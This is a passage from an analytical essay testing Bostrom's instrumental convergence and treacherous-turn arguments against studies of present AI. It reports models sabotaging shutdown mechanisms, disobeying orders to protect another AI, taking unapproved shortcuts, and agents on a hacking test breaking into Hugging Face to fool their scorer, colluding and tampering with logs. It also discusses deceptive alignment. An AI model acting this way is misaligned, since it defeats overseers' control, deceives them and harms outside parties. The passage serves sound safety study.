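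An agent whose goal covers only a small region could still be dangerous to the people who live there. A machine whose goal concerned only the Earth might have reason to rearrange it in a way that left no room for us, and it could do so without sending any probes into space.

Bostrom also says, in a footnote, that further expansion remains worthwhile even for an impatient agent that discounts the future exponentially. The speed of light keeps the agent's resources from growing exponentially, so the present value of what a probe will bring in shrinks the further in the future it is launched. But the present value of the resources needed to launch it shrinks too.

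This is correct, but it only shows that discounting won't make an agent *stop* expanding. Suppose launching a probe uses 1 unit of resources and brings in 2 units ten periods later. If the agent launches it at time *t*, the unit used is worth dᵗ today and the 2 units gained are worth 2dᵗ⁺¹⁰. The launch is worthwhile if 2d¹⁰ is more than 1, whatever *t* is. An agent with *d* = 0.95 will launch a probe today and another in a million years, while an agent with *d* = 0.9 will never launch any. If launching probes used no resources, both agents would launch them. Bostrom's wording allows for this, since he says the two amounts shrink together "modulo a constant factor", and the ten-period delay is part of that factor. In another footnote, he accepts that a singleton with a very high discount rate might not invest in some technologies.

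A commenter on the LessWrong post *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, summarizing the case for worrying, makes a stronger claim about modest goals. The commenter says that every goal people have imagined for a superintelligence would very likely lead to catastrophe once they spelled it out in detail, and that people have tried hard to think of exceptions and failed. But the machine whose goal ends after 20 periods is an exception, at least on paper. Still, nobody has yet found a goal that would be safe in a superintelligence, that would make it useful, and that developers know how to give it. That is a serious problem for developers, though it doesn't mean that nearly all goals are dangerous.

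### Caring about how it gets there

A maximizer might dislike seizing power and include that dislike in its calculations, just as the pi machine could lose utility by robbing someone. Thorstad observes that most people find world domination unappealing, and that this keeps them from seeking it, along with the expectation that they would fail.

How strong this aversion must be depends on the goal's other features. In the takeover example with *d* = 0.95, cooperation is worth 20 units and a certain takeover about 72, so a one-off penalty of more than 52 units would prevent the takeover. Restraining a more patient machine, with a higher *d*, would take a larger penalty. It would have to exceed about 718 units at *d* = 0.99 and about 8,800 at *d* = 0.999.

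This problem goes away if there is a limit to how much value the goal can assign to an outcome. Suppose the worst possible outcome for the orchids is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. The machine can then gain at most 1 for the orchids by seizing power, so a penalty of 2 for doing so outweighs any gain, however much weight the machine gives to the future. An aversion to seizing power is therefore much more reliable in a machine whose goal has such a limit.

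What exactly the machine dislikes also matters. A machine whose goal is to minimize the number of takeovers might take over the world itself to stop several rivals from trying. To rule this out, the machine has to care specifically about its own actions.

Even then, its idea of seizing power may differ from ours. Ngo and colleagues describe a system that has learned to value both honesty and making as much money as possible. If its concept of honesty differs even slightly from ours, it can probably think of some schemes that it considers honest and we don't, and it will have a strong reason to choose those. Following Yudkowsky, they call this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. Similarly, a machine with a sincere aversion to seizing power might see nothing wrong with buying most of a country's companies and lending money to its politicians.

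Tarsney concludes that if agents can have such preferences, no instrumental goal is absolutely convergent, because an agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to any particular action. But he thinks it is natural to suppose that an agent we know nothing about is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. Agents might then still be more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

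Suppose, for example, that power is worth 3 units to a machine as a means to its other goals. Suppose also that the machine places some value on seizing power for its own sake, and that this value is equally likely to fall anywhere from −10 (strong dislike) to +10 (strong liking). The machine will seek power if this value is above −3, which is true for 13 of the 20 units in the range, a 65 per cent chance.

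The people who design a machine do not share this ignorance. They can train it to avoid seizing power, and they have good reason to. If their training moved the whole range down by 8 units, to between −18 and +2, the machine would seek power in only 25 per cent of cases. Tarsney allows for this, saying that future systems may predictably have values that disincline them to seek power.

Bostrom's 2012 paper describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence will do, and reasoning from convergent instrumental goals is only one of them. If its designers are competent, we can also look at what they wanted it to do. If they made it by copying a human brain in detail, it may have kept some of that person's motives, although Bostrom warns that the copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them. Convergence is most useful for prediction when we know little about an agent's final goals,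 so evidence that training reliably produces a particular aversion should count for more than an argument that assumes we know little about those goals.

It is hard to know whether training has made a system averse to seeking power. Ngo and colleagues point out that power often helps a system achieve the useful results that people reward. If people reward those results and punish the power-seeking they notice, they may teach the system to seek power discreetly, or only where nobody is watching closely.

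### Where long-range goals might come from

If advanced systems care only about their current task, they will lack most of the reasons for a takeover. Ngo and colleagues think such narrow goals are unlikely. They imagine that developers first train a large neural network to predict data and then adjust it with rewards based on human feedback. In their account, the system learns to plan, that is, to choose actions by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours. They expect planning to become more common because it is an efficient way to do difficult tasks, especially long ones.

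They then give several reasons why the goals a system learns may reach further than the tasks it practised on. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, learned from human feedback to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French. It seems to have learned something like general obedience, which a more advanced system might extend to much longer and more ambitious instructions. Similarly, people can grow up wanting the approval of those around them and then use social media to seek the approval of millions. An unrestricted goal may also be simpler for a network to represent than a restricted one, such as following instructions only until a certain time.

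These reasons support some kinds of ambition better than others. Ngo and colleagues call a goal broadly scoped if it applies to long timeframes, large scales, a wide range of tasks or unprecedented situations. The French example is evidence about the range of tasks, but a system could follow any instruction in any language and still have no goal beyond its current instruction. The point about simplicity is also less worrying for such goals, because "finish this job" ends when the job is done and needs no extra clause about when to stop.

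Long-range goals may also come from commercial demand for agents that can work for weeks without help. This demand gives developers good reason to train systems directly on long tasks. Ngo and colleagues mention scientific research and running large organizations as examples of such tasks.

A long task does not require a long-range final goal. A contractor can spend three years building a hospital and want nothing more from it after handing it over. Similarly, an agent that works on a piece of software for six weeks may want only that the software passes its tests at the end. During those weeks it has reasons to keep running and to obtain more computing power, and it might well take some without permission, which could do real damage. But it would gain nothing from a takeover whose benefits came only after the deadline.

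How far into the future a system's goal extends depends partly on what developers reward. Suppose two companies train systems to write ten-year business plans. One company rewards its system the same afternoon, based on what a panel of managers thinks of the plan. The other waits ten years and rewards its system based on the profits. The first system has to reason about the next ten years, but it can do well with a goal that ends that afternoon. The second system's success depends on what happens over those ten years. Few developers can wait that long, so unless they simulate the ten years, they will mostly train systems on results that arrive quickly.

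Even so, training on quick results might indirectly favour long-range goals. Ngo and colleagues describe how this could happen if a system has the wrong goal and understands that it is in training. If the goal concerns only the present, the system acts on it at once and gets a low reward, and training changes the goal. If the goal concerns the distant future, the system has a reason to behave well for now, which they call deceptive alignment. Good behaviour earns a high reward, so training is unlikely to change the goal, and people become more likely to trust and use the system. Training would then tend to remove short-range bad goals and leave long-range ones in place.

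A comment on another LessWrong post, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, makes the same point by comparing numbers of goals. Training adjusts a system to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors. Almost any long-term goal would give the system a reason to keep its loss low, so that training didn't change the goal, but very few short-term goals would.

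Like the counting arguments about shutdown, this argument gives little evidence about which goal training will produce. Doing the current task well is one of the few short-term goals that work. Training rewards that goal directly, and a system can acquire it without understanding its own situation or planning to deceive anyone. Deceptive alignment requires a system to develop a long-range goal, and enough understanding of its training to protect that goal, before training gives it a more ordinary one. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, and it becomes easier to imagine as systems learn more about how people train them.

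A system could also come to seek power without working out that power is useful. Many useful tasks involve acquiring resources, so training may reward a system for acquiring them so consistently that it comes to want them for their own sake. Ngo and colleagues compare this to the way humans evolved to want social approval, which helped our ancestors survive and have children. The range of the system's goal would still matter, because a system that wanted more computers for today's task would be much less dangerous than one that wanted as many as possible for ever.

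Training could also leave a system with a mixture of goals. Suppose a machine has many modest goals, worth 99 units in total, which it fully achieves by cooperating with people. It also has one long-range goal, which is worth 1 unit if it cooperates and 20 if it takes over. A successful takeover would leave its modest goals intact, but a failed one would achieve none of its goals. With only the long-range goal, the machine would attempt a takeover if its chance of success was above 5 per cent. With all its goals, it needs a chance of about 84 per cent, because it has more to lose. Its modest goals therefore restrain it while it has strong rivals. With a decisive strategic advantage, its chance of success might well exceed 84 per cent, and the long-range goal would then lead it to take over.

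## What present AI systems show

In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI behaves well while it is weak, then turns against its makers once they can no longer stop it. If a dangerous AI would act this way, the good behaviour of present systems is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

### What a clean record is worth

The treacherous turn is instrumental convergence applied to concealment. Suppose a machine's goal is worth 100 to it if its makers release it, and 0 if they find fault with it and retrain it. During a test it could take a forbidden shortcut worth 5. The shortcut is worth taking only if the makers have less than a 5 per cent chance of noticing, so the machine behaves well under close supervision. This calculation doesn't depend on the goal. A machine that wants to cure malaria has the same reason to pass its tests as one that wants to calculate pi, so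 the makers can't tell from a pass which one they have.

Bostrom also describes treacherous turns that involve no deceit. A machine might cooperate for years because cooperation is its best plan, then stop when it finds a better one, so checking whether it was lying would not have revealed the danger.

Danaher discussed the treacherous turn in 2014 as Bostrom's answer to people who want to test an AI in a confined setting before releasing it. He found the answer plausible but thought it had a serious drawback. If a dangerous machine and a safe one behave the same in every test, no amount of good behaviour can rule out a treacherous turn, and an existing machine might already be waiting to turn. Danaher expected Bostrom to lower his estimate of the danger as reassuring evidence accumulated, but couldn't find that qualification in the chapter.

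The strength of this objection depends on how reliably a treacherous machine would pass tests. Suppose, for illustration, that you think there is a 10 per cent chance that a machine is treacherous, and it passes 300 tests. If a treacherous machine would pass every time, the chance is still 10 per cent. But if it would fail one test in 100 on average, independently each time, it would pass all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time, and the chance that it is treacherous falls to about 0.5 per cent. Good behaviour is therefore evidence against treachery unless the machine would conceal its goal perfectly or can tell which tests matter.

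Concealment takes skill, so systems too weak to hide a goal well should sometimes reveal it, which makes their behavior more informative than that of a much more capable machine. Researchers can also look for goals in a system's internal workings, where hiding them may be harder, and compare systems of different sizes to see whether the traits Bostrom assumes grow stronger. Each method could fail. For example, a dangerous goal might first appear in a system that already hides it well, or a trend across sizes might not continue.

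### Asking models to choose

Coherence is the easiest of these traits to measure. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 language models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary, and each model had to choose the state it would prefer by answering "A" or "B". They asked about each pair several times, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each option.

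They then looked for a utility scale that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome gets an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ, which allows for some inconsistency:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x scores higher than y by exactly their combined spread, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. When a single scale predicts most of the model's choices, its preferences are close to coherent.

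The fit improved as models got larger. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples tested, whereas random answers would produce them in a quarter. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes, as the expected-utility formula requires. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

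*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the basic procedure on seven newer models, with choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the fitted scales correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. The pattern that Mazeika and colleagues found therefore extends beyond the models they tested.

The consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found in models' preferences may still be partly a result of their method. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' taste in films, cites evidence that changing the order of the options or negating a statement makes answers less consistent. It uses forced choices anyway, because models tend to hedge when asked open questions. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, which removes the order effect from the data, but a model's individual choices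 can still depend on order. Suppose a model picks x 90 per cent of the time when x comes first and 20 per cent when it comes second. The average is 55 per cent, so the accuracy test counts the model as preferring x, though its choice depends mostly on the order. An agent at work sees a decision in only one form, so the average may not predict what it will choose.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another reading of the inconsistencies, in which a single model contains several rankings rather than one noisy one. Such a model would resemble a committee more than a maximizer. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numbers, such as how much a certain person would pay for a flight or an apartment, and found that no single utility function came close to reproducing the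 answers. But the models were estimating somebody else's preferences, and a model could do that badly while still having consistent preferences of its own.

Forced choices also can't reveal the preferential gaps that Thornley describes, because the model has to pick an option. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a better test would be to add a dollar to one option and see whether the model then consistently chose it.

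If the trend towards coherence is real, it supports the premise that advanced systems will be something like expected-utility maximizers, but a system might rank questionnaire answers coherently without ever acting on that ranking. Bostrom's argument also depends on what the utilities favour. Mazeika and colleagues rated their outcomes by how much power each would give an AI. Models moderately favoured non-coercive power, regardless of model size. Larger models mostly disliked coercive power, although a few capable ones did not. These results are somewhat reassuring, but a machine preparing a treacherous turn would give the same answers.

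Two other results from Mazeika and colleagues are closer to Bostrom's derivation. They described 20 situations in which one of two starting points was more likely to lead to a good outcome. In larger models, the value placed on each starting point more closely matched the value of the outcomes it was likely to lead to, and this effect disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. So the larger the model, the more its answers reflect valuing some states as means to others. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, especially strong preferences. That resembles goal-content integrity, though the researchers say it doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

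Mazeika and colleagues tested long-range preferences by offering models 1,000 dollars now or a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices, and increasingly those of larger models, fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of a delayed sum falls steeply at first and then more slowly. They conclude that such models give considerable weight to the future. But hyperbolic discounting also makes an agent go back on its plans. Suppose an agent divides each sum by one plus the number of months it has to wait. It prefers 100 dollars today to 150 next month, because 150 / 2 is only 75. If both payments are a year further away, it prefers to wait for the 150, since 150 / 14 is more than 100 / 13. When the year is up, it will change its mind and take the 100, so it can't rely on itself to carry out its long-term plans even though it cares about the distant future.

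### Systematic and random errors

A machine can also fail to be a maximizer by making a different mistake every time. A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kilos too high has a bias, and one that is as often 3 kilos too high as 3 kilos too low has only variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide the errors of language models in the same way:

Error = bias² + variance

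Error-incoherence = variance / error

If a scale reads 1 kilo too high half the time and 5 kilos too high the other half, its bias is 3 and its variance is 4. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the sum of the squared bias and the variance, which here is 4/(9 + 4), or about 31 per cent. It would be close to 0 for a model that consistently pursued the wrong goal and close to 1 for a model whose failures had nothing in common.

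Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, generally collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. The share of the error that was random grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among answers to the same question, those that followed longer reasoning were less consistent, though about as accurate, which suggests that the pattern doesn't arise only because hard questions take longer.

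On easy questions, random error made up a smaller share of total error in the larger Qwen3 models than in the smaller ones. On the hardest questions, that share stayed the same or grew with model size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they got better at targeting the right point faster than they got better at moving towards it consistently.

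These results count against the premise that greater capability brings coherence. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than scheming. A takeover would require a very long chain of actions, and present models are least consistent over such chains.

But error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes more reliable. If a larger model cuts its squared bias from 50 to 5 and its variance from 50 to 15, its error-incoherence rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Mistakes on science questions are also a poor guide to goals, since a chess player who blunders differently in every game still wants to win. Averaging several attempts also reduces variance, and even a machine that can't undo its actions can draft several plans before it acts on one.

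Hägele and colleagues make a more important concession to Bostrom about badly specified objectives. Their tasks had clear right answers, so rewarding the wrong thing was hardly an issue. They worry that where developers do specify the objective badly, the resulting bias would become the main source of error as the others shrink. A very capable system would then pursue the wrong objective quite consistently.

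### Rewards for correct answers

Reinforcement learning rewards a language model for results, so models trained this way are a natural place to look for instrumental reasoning. In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues built a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to test whether such models are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 tasks cover six kinds of behavior, such as a model evading shutdown, running copies of itself or appearing aligned for strategic reasons. Another language model checks each answer for instrumental reasoning.

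Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, ran the benchmark on 16 successive versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, to separate the effect of training from other differences between models. Training used example answers first, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check, such as those in mathematics and coding. GPT-4o judged the model's benchmark answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged them again as a check.

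| Stage of training | Answers GPT-4o judged instrumental | Agreement between the two judges |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After better and worse pairs | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| Final version | 11.8% | 88.2% |

According to GPT-4o's judgments, reinforcement learning first raised the rate and then lowered it to well below its starting level. A larger model from the same family also ended with a lower rate, 22.4 per cent compared with 35.5 per cent at the start. Alparslan and colleagues found that the menacing tone of some questions did not explain the pattern.

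Gemini, the second judge, provides less support than it seems to. The two percentages in each row of the table add up to about 100, as they would if Gemini had found almost nothing instrumental at any stage. At the first and last stages, the average gap between the judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's average score, as it would if Gemini had scored every answer at zero. The rise and fall may therefore appear only in GPT-4o's scores. Alparslan and colleagues warn against relying on the absolute rates.

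Even if the fall were reliable, it would be evidence about only one kind of training. Acquiring resources does not help a model solve an algebra problem, so rewarding right answers does little to encourage resource-seeking. Training an agent to run a business might have a different effect. The questions are also hypothetical, and some are leading. One asks how the model would handle climate sceptics at a conference it is organizing, and whether it would take steps that people might not immediately notice.

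### Orders to shut down

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave thirteen models a simple task on a computer that was due to shut down before they had finished. Its paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports that in more than 100,000 trials, several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that they could complete the task. How often they did so depended on how clearly the instructions told them to allow the shutdown and on where those instructions appeared.

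A Google DeepMind team thought this sensitivity explained the result. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to finish what it saw as its main job. When the instructions said that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

Palisade had also tried stricter instructions, including one to prioritise allowing the shutdown over "literally any other instruction". Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* quotes Palisade as finding that removing the ambiguity reduced resistance but often did not eliminate it. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, however, Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter prompts. So ambiguity seems to explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour much better than Grok 4's, which it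 explains poorly.

The two sides are also closer than the words "self-preservation" and "ambiguity" suggest. Bostrom's machine would resist shutdown because it had work left to do, and Google DeepMind found the same reason in Gemini's reasoning. The experiment supports the premise about instrumental reasoning, at least for a newly assigned task, but it gives no evidence of a general wish to keep running for the sake of later goals. Researchers could test for such a wish by ordering the shutdown after the model had handed in its work, since a model that cared only about finishing would then have no reason to object.

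The Google DeepMind result shows that a sentence in the instructions can change what some present models try to achieve. Once obeying the shutdown order matters more to a model than finishing its task, it has nothing to gain by resisting. Similarly, the pi machine would not resist if its makers credited it with its missing digits. A superintelligence might not take its goals from its instructions as these models do.

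Toback (2026), in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, describes newer experiments in which researchers in California tested seven models in scenarios where following an order would shut down another AI. Some models disobeyed. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the prompts had not mentioned protecting the other model. Protecting another model doesn't follow from Bostrom's argument unless that model would help with the first one's goal. The researchers suggested to Fortune (2026) that the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents, and the models may also have been copying human behaviour from their training data.

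### Shortcuts in ordinary work

Experiments like these often put models in dramatic situations, which may prompt them to play a role. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) sought more mundane situations. They gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a forbidden or permitted shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credit. The agent can reduce the team's usage and request more credit, or take credit from another team without the required approval. The researchers ran eight versions of each task three times per model, for 1,680 runs in all.

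Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did not take it in any run. Each model had 168 runs, so a model with no recorded cases could still have a true rate of about 2 per cent.

Comparing the versions gives better evidence of why models took the shortcut. When it was forbidden, models took it in 4 of 210 runs if the official procedure was available and in 37 of 210 if that procedure could not succeed. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models used it 7.6 percentage points more often if it helped with the task than if it didn't. These results are better evidence of instrumental reasoning than questionnaire answers, because the versions varied how useful the shortcut was and the models' behavior changed accordingly.

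Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. The official procedure still worked in those runs, so even a ruthless maximizer had no need of the shortcut. The result is therefore weak evidence against maximizing, even though a maximizer should break more rules when more is at stake. Raising the stakes after blocking the official route would be a better test.

The runs were short and the goals ended with the task, so they are weak evidence about long-range goals. The models also differed widely. When the official route was blocked, GLM-5.1 took the other team's credit and wrote that finance would sort it out later, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also reran the blocked version on the two Gemini models, using the three tasks with the most shortcuts. Reminding the models of the policy, or giving them an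 approved way to report the obstacle, cut the shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4. Bostrom's maximizer would not respond to a reminder of rules it already knew unless breaking them had become worse for its goal.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside investigators study the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Nearly all were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

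Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way. They looked for a way to fool the program that would score them, which they thought would check how they had reached their answers. METR concludes that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about this program, not to steal solutions. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to get around.

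This was power-seeking by a plain definition, because the agents sought access that would let them influence an outcome. It also has the structure of Bostrom's derivation. The agents' goal was a passing score. To get one they needed to know about the scorer, and to learn about it they needed to get into somebody else's computers.

The case does not show the agents seeking unlimited power. Their goal, a passing score, was local, and access to Hugging Face was useful only as long as it might help them reach it. Their interest dropped sharply when the break-in produced nothing useful for fooling the scorer, but many of their runs ended at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much that failure contributed to the drop. The case supports the premise about instrumental reasoning quite strongly, but it hardly supports the premise about long-range goals at all. It also shows that an agent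 that wants nothing beyond the end of a test can still do an outside company serious harm before the test is over.

The agents don't look much like simple maximizers of their own scores either. Some ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks to collect information for the others. An agent whose task was already beyond saving had nothing to lose by this, and agents recruiting others made that argument to some of them. But METR also found a general inclination to help other agents, and one researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some settings. These agents had a common problem, a way to communicate and a habit of working together, which begins to explain why AI systems would cooperate with each other against the people in charge of them, a question Kokotajlo's scenario of a coalition left open.

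The systems did not carry out a treacherous turn, because they joined the attack long before they were strong enough to be safe from the consequences. They joined even though they recognized in their reasoning that it was outside their task and unethical. They tampered with some records of their actions, but where they gave a reason, it was to deceive the automated scorer, not people. They seem to have made little effort to disguise their reasoning, which is how the investigators could read it, and slips like this make the conduct of weaker systems informative.

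The investigation supports only limited conclusions. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse them, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their remit also excluded the questions that matter most for predicting a more capable system: how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Developers will presumably train later models not to do what these agents did. If the training works, it may remove the motive, or it may teach the models to keep it out of the reasoning that people read. The next test would find no problem in either case.
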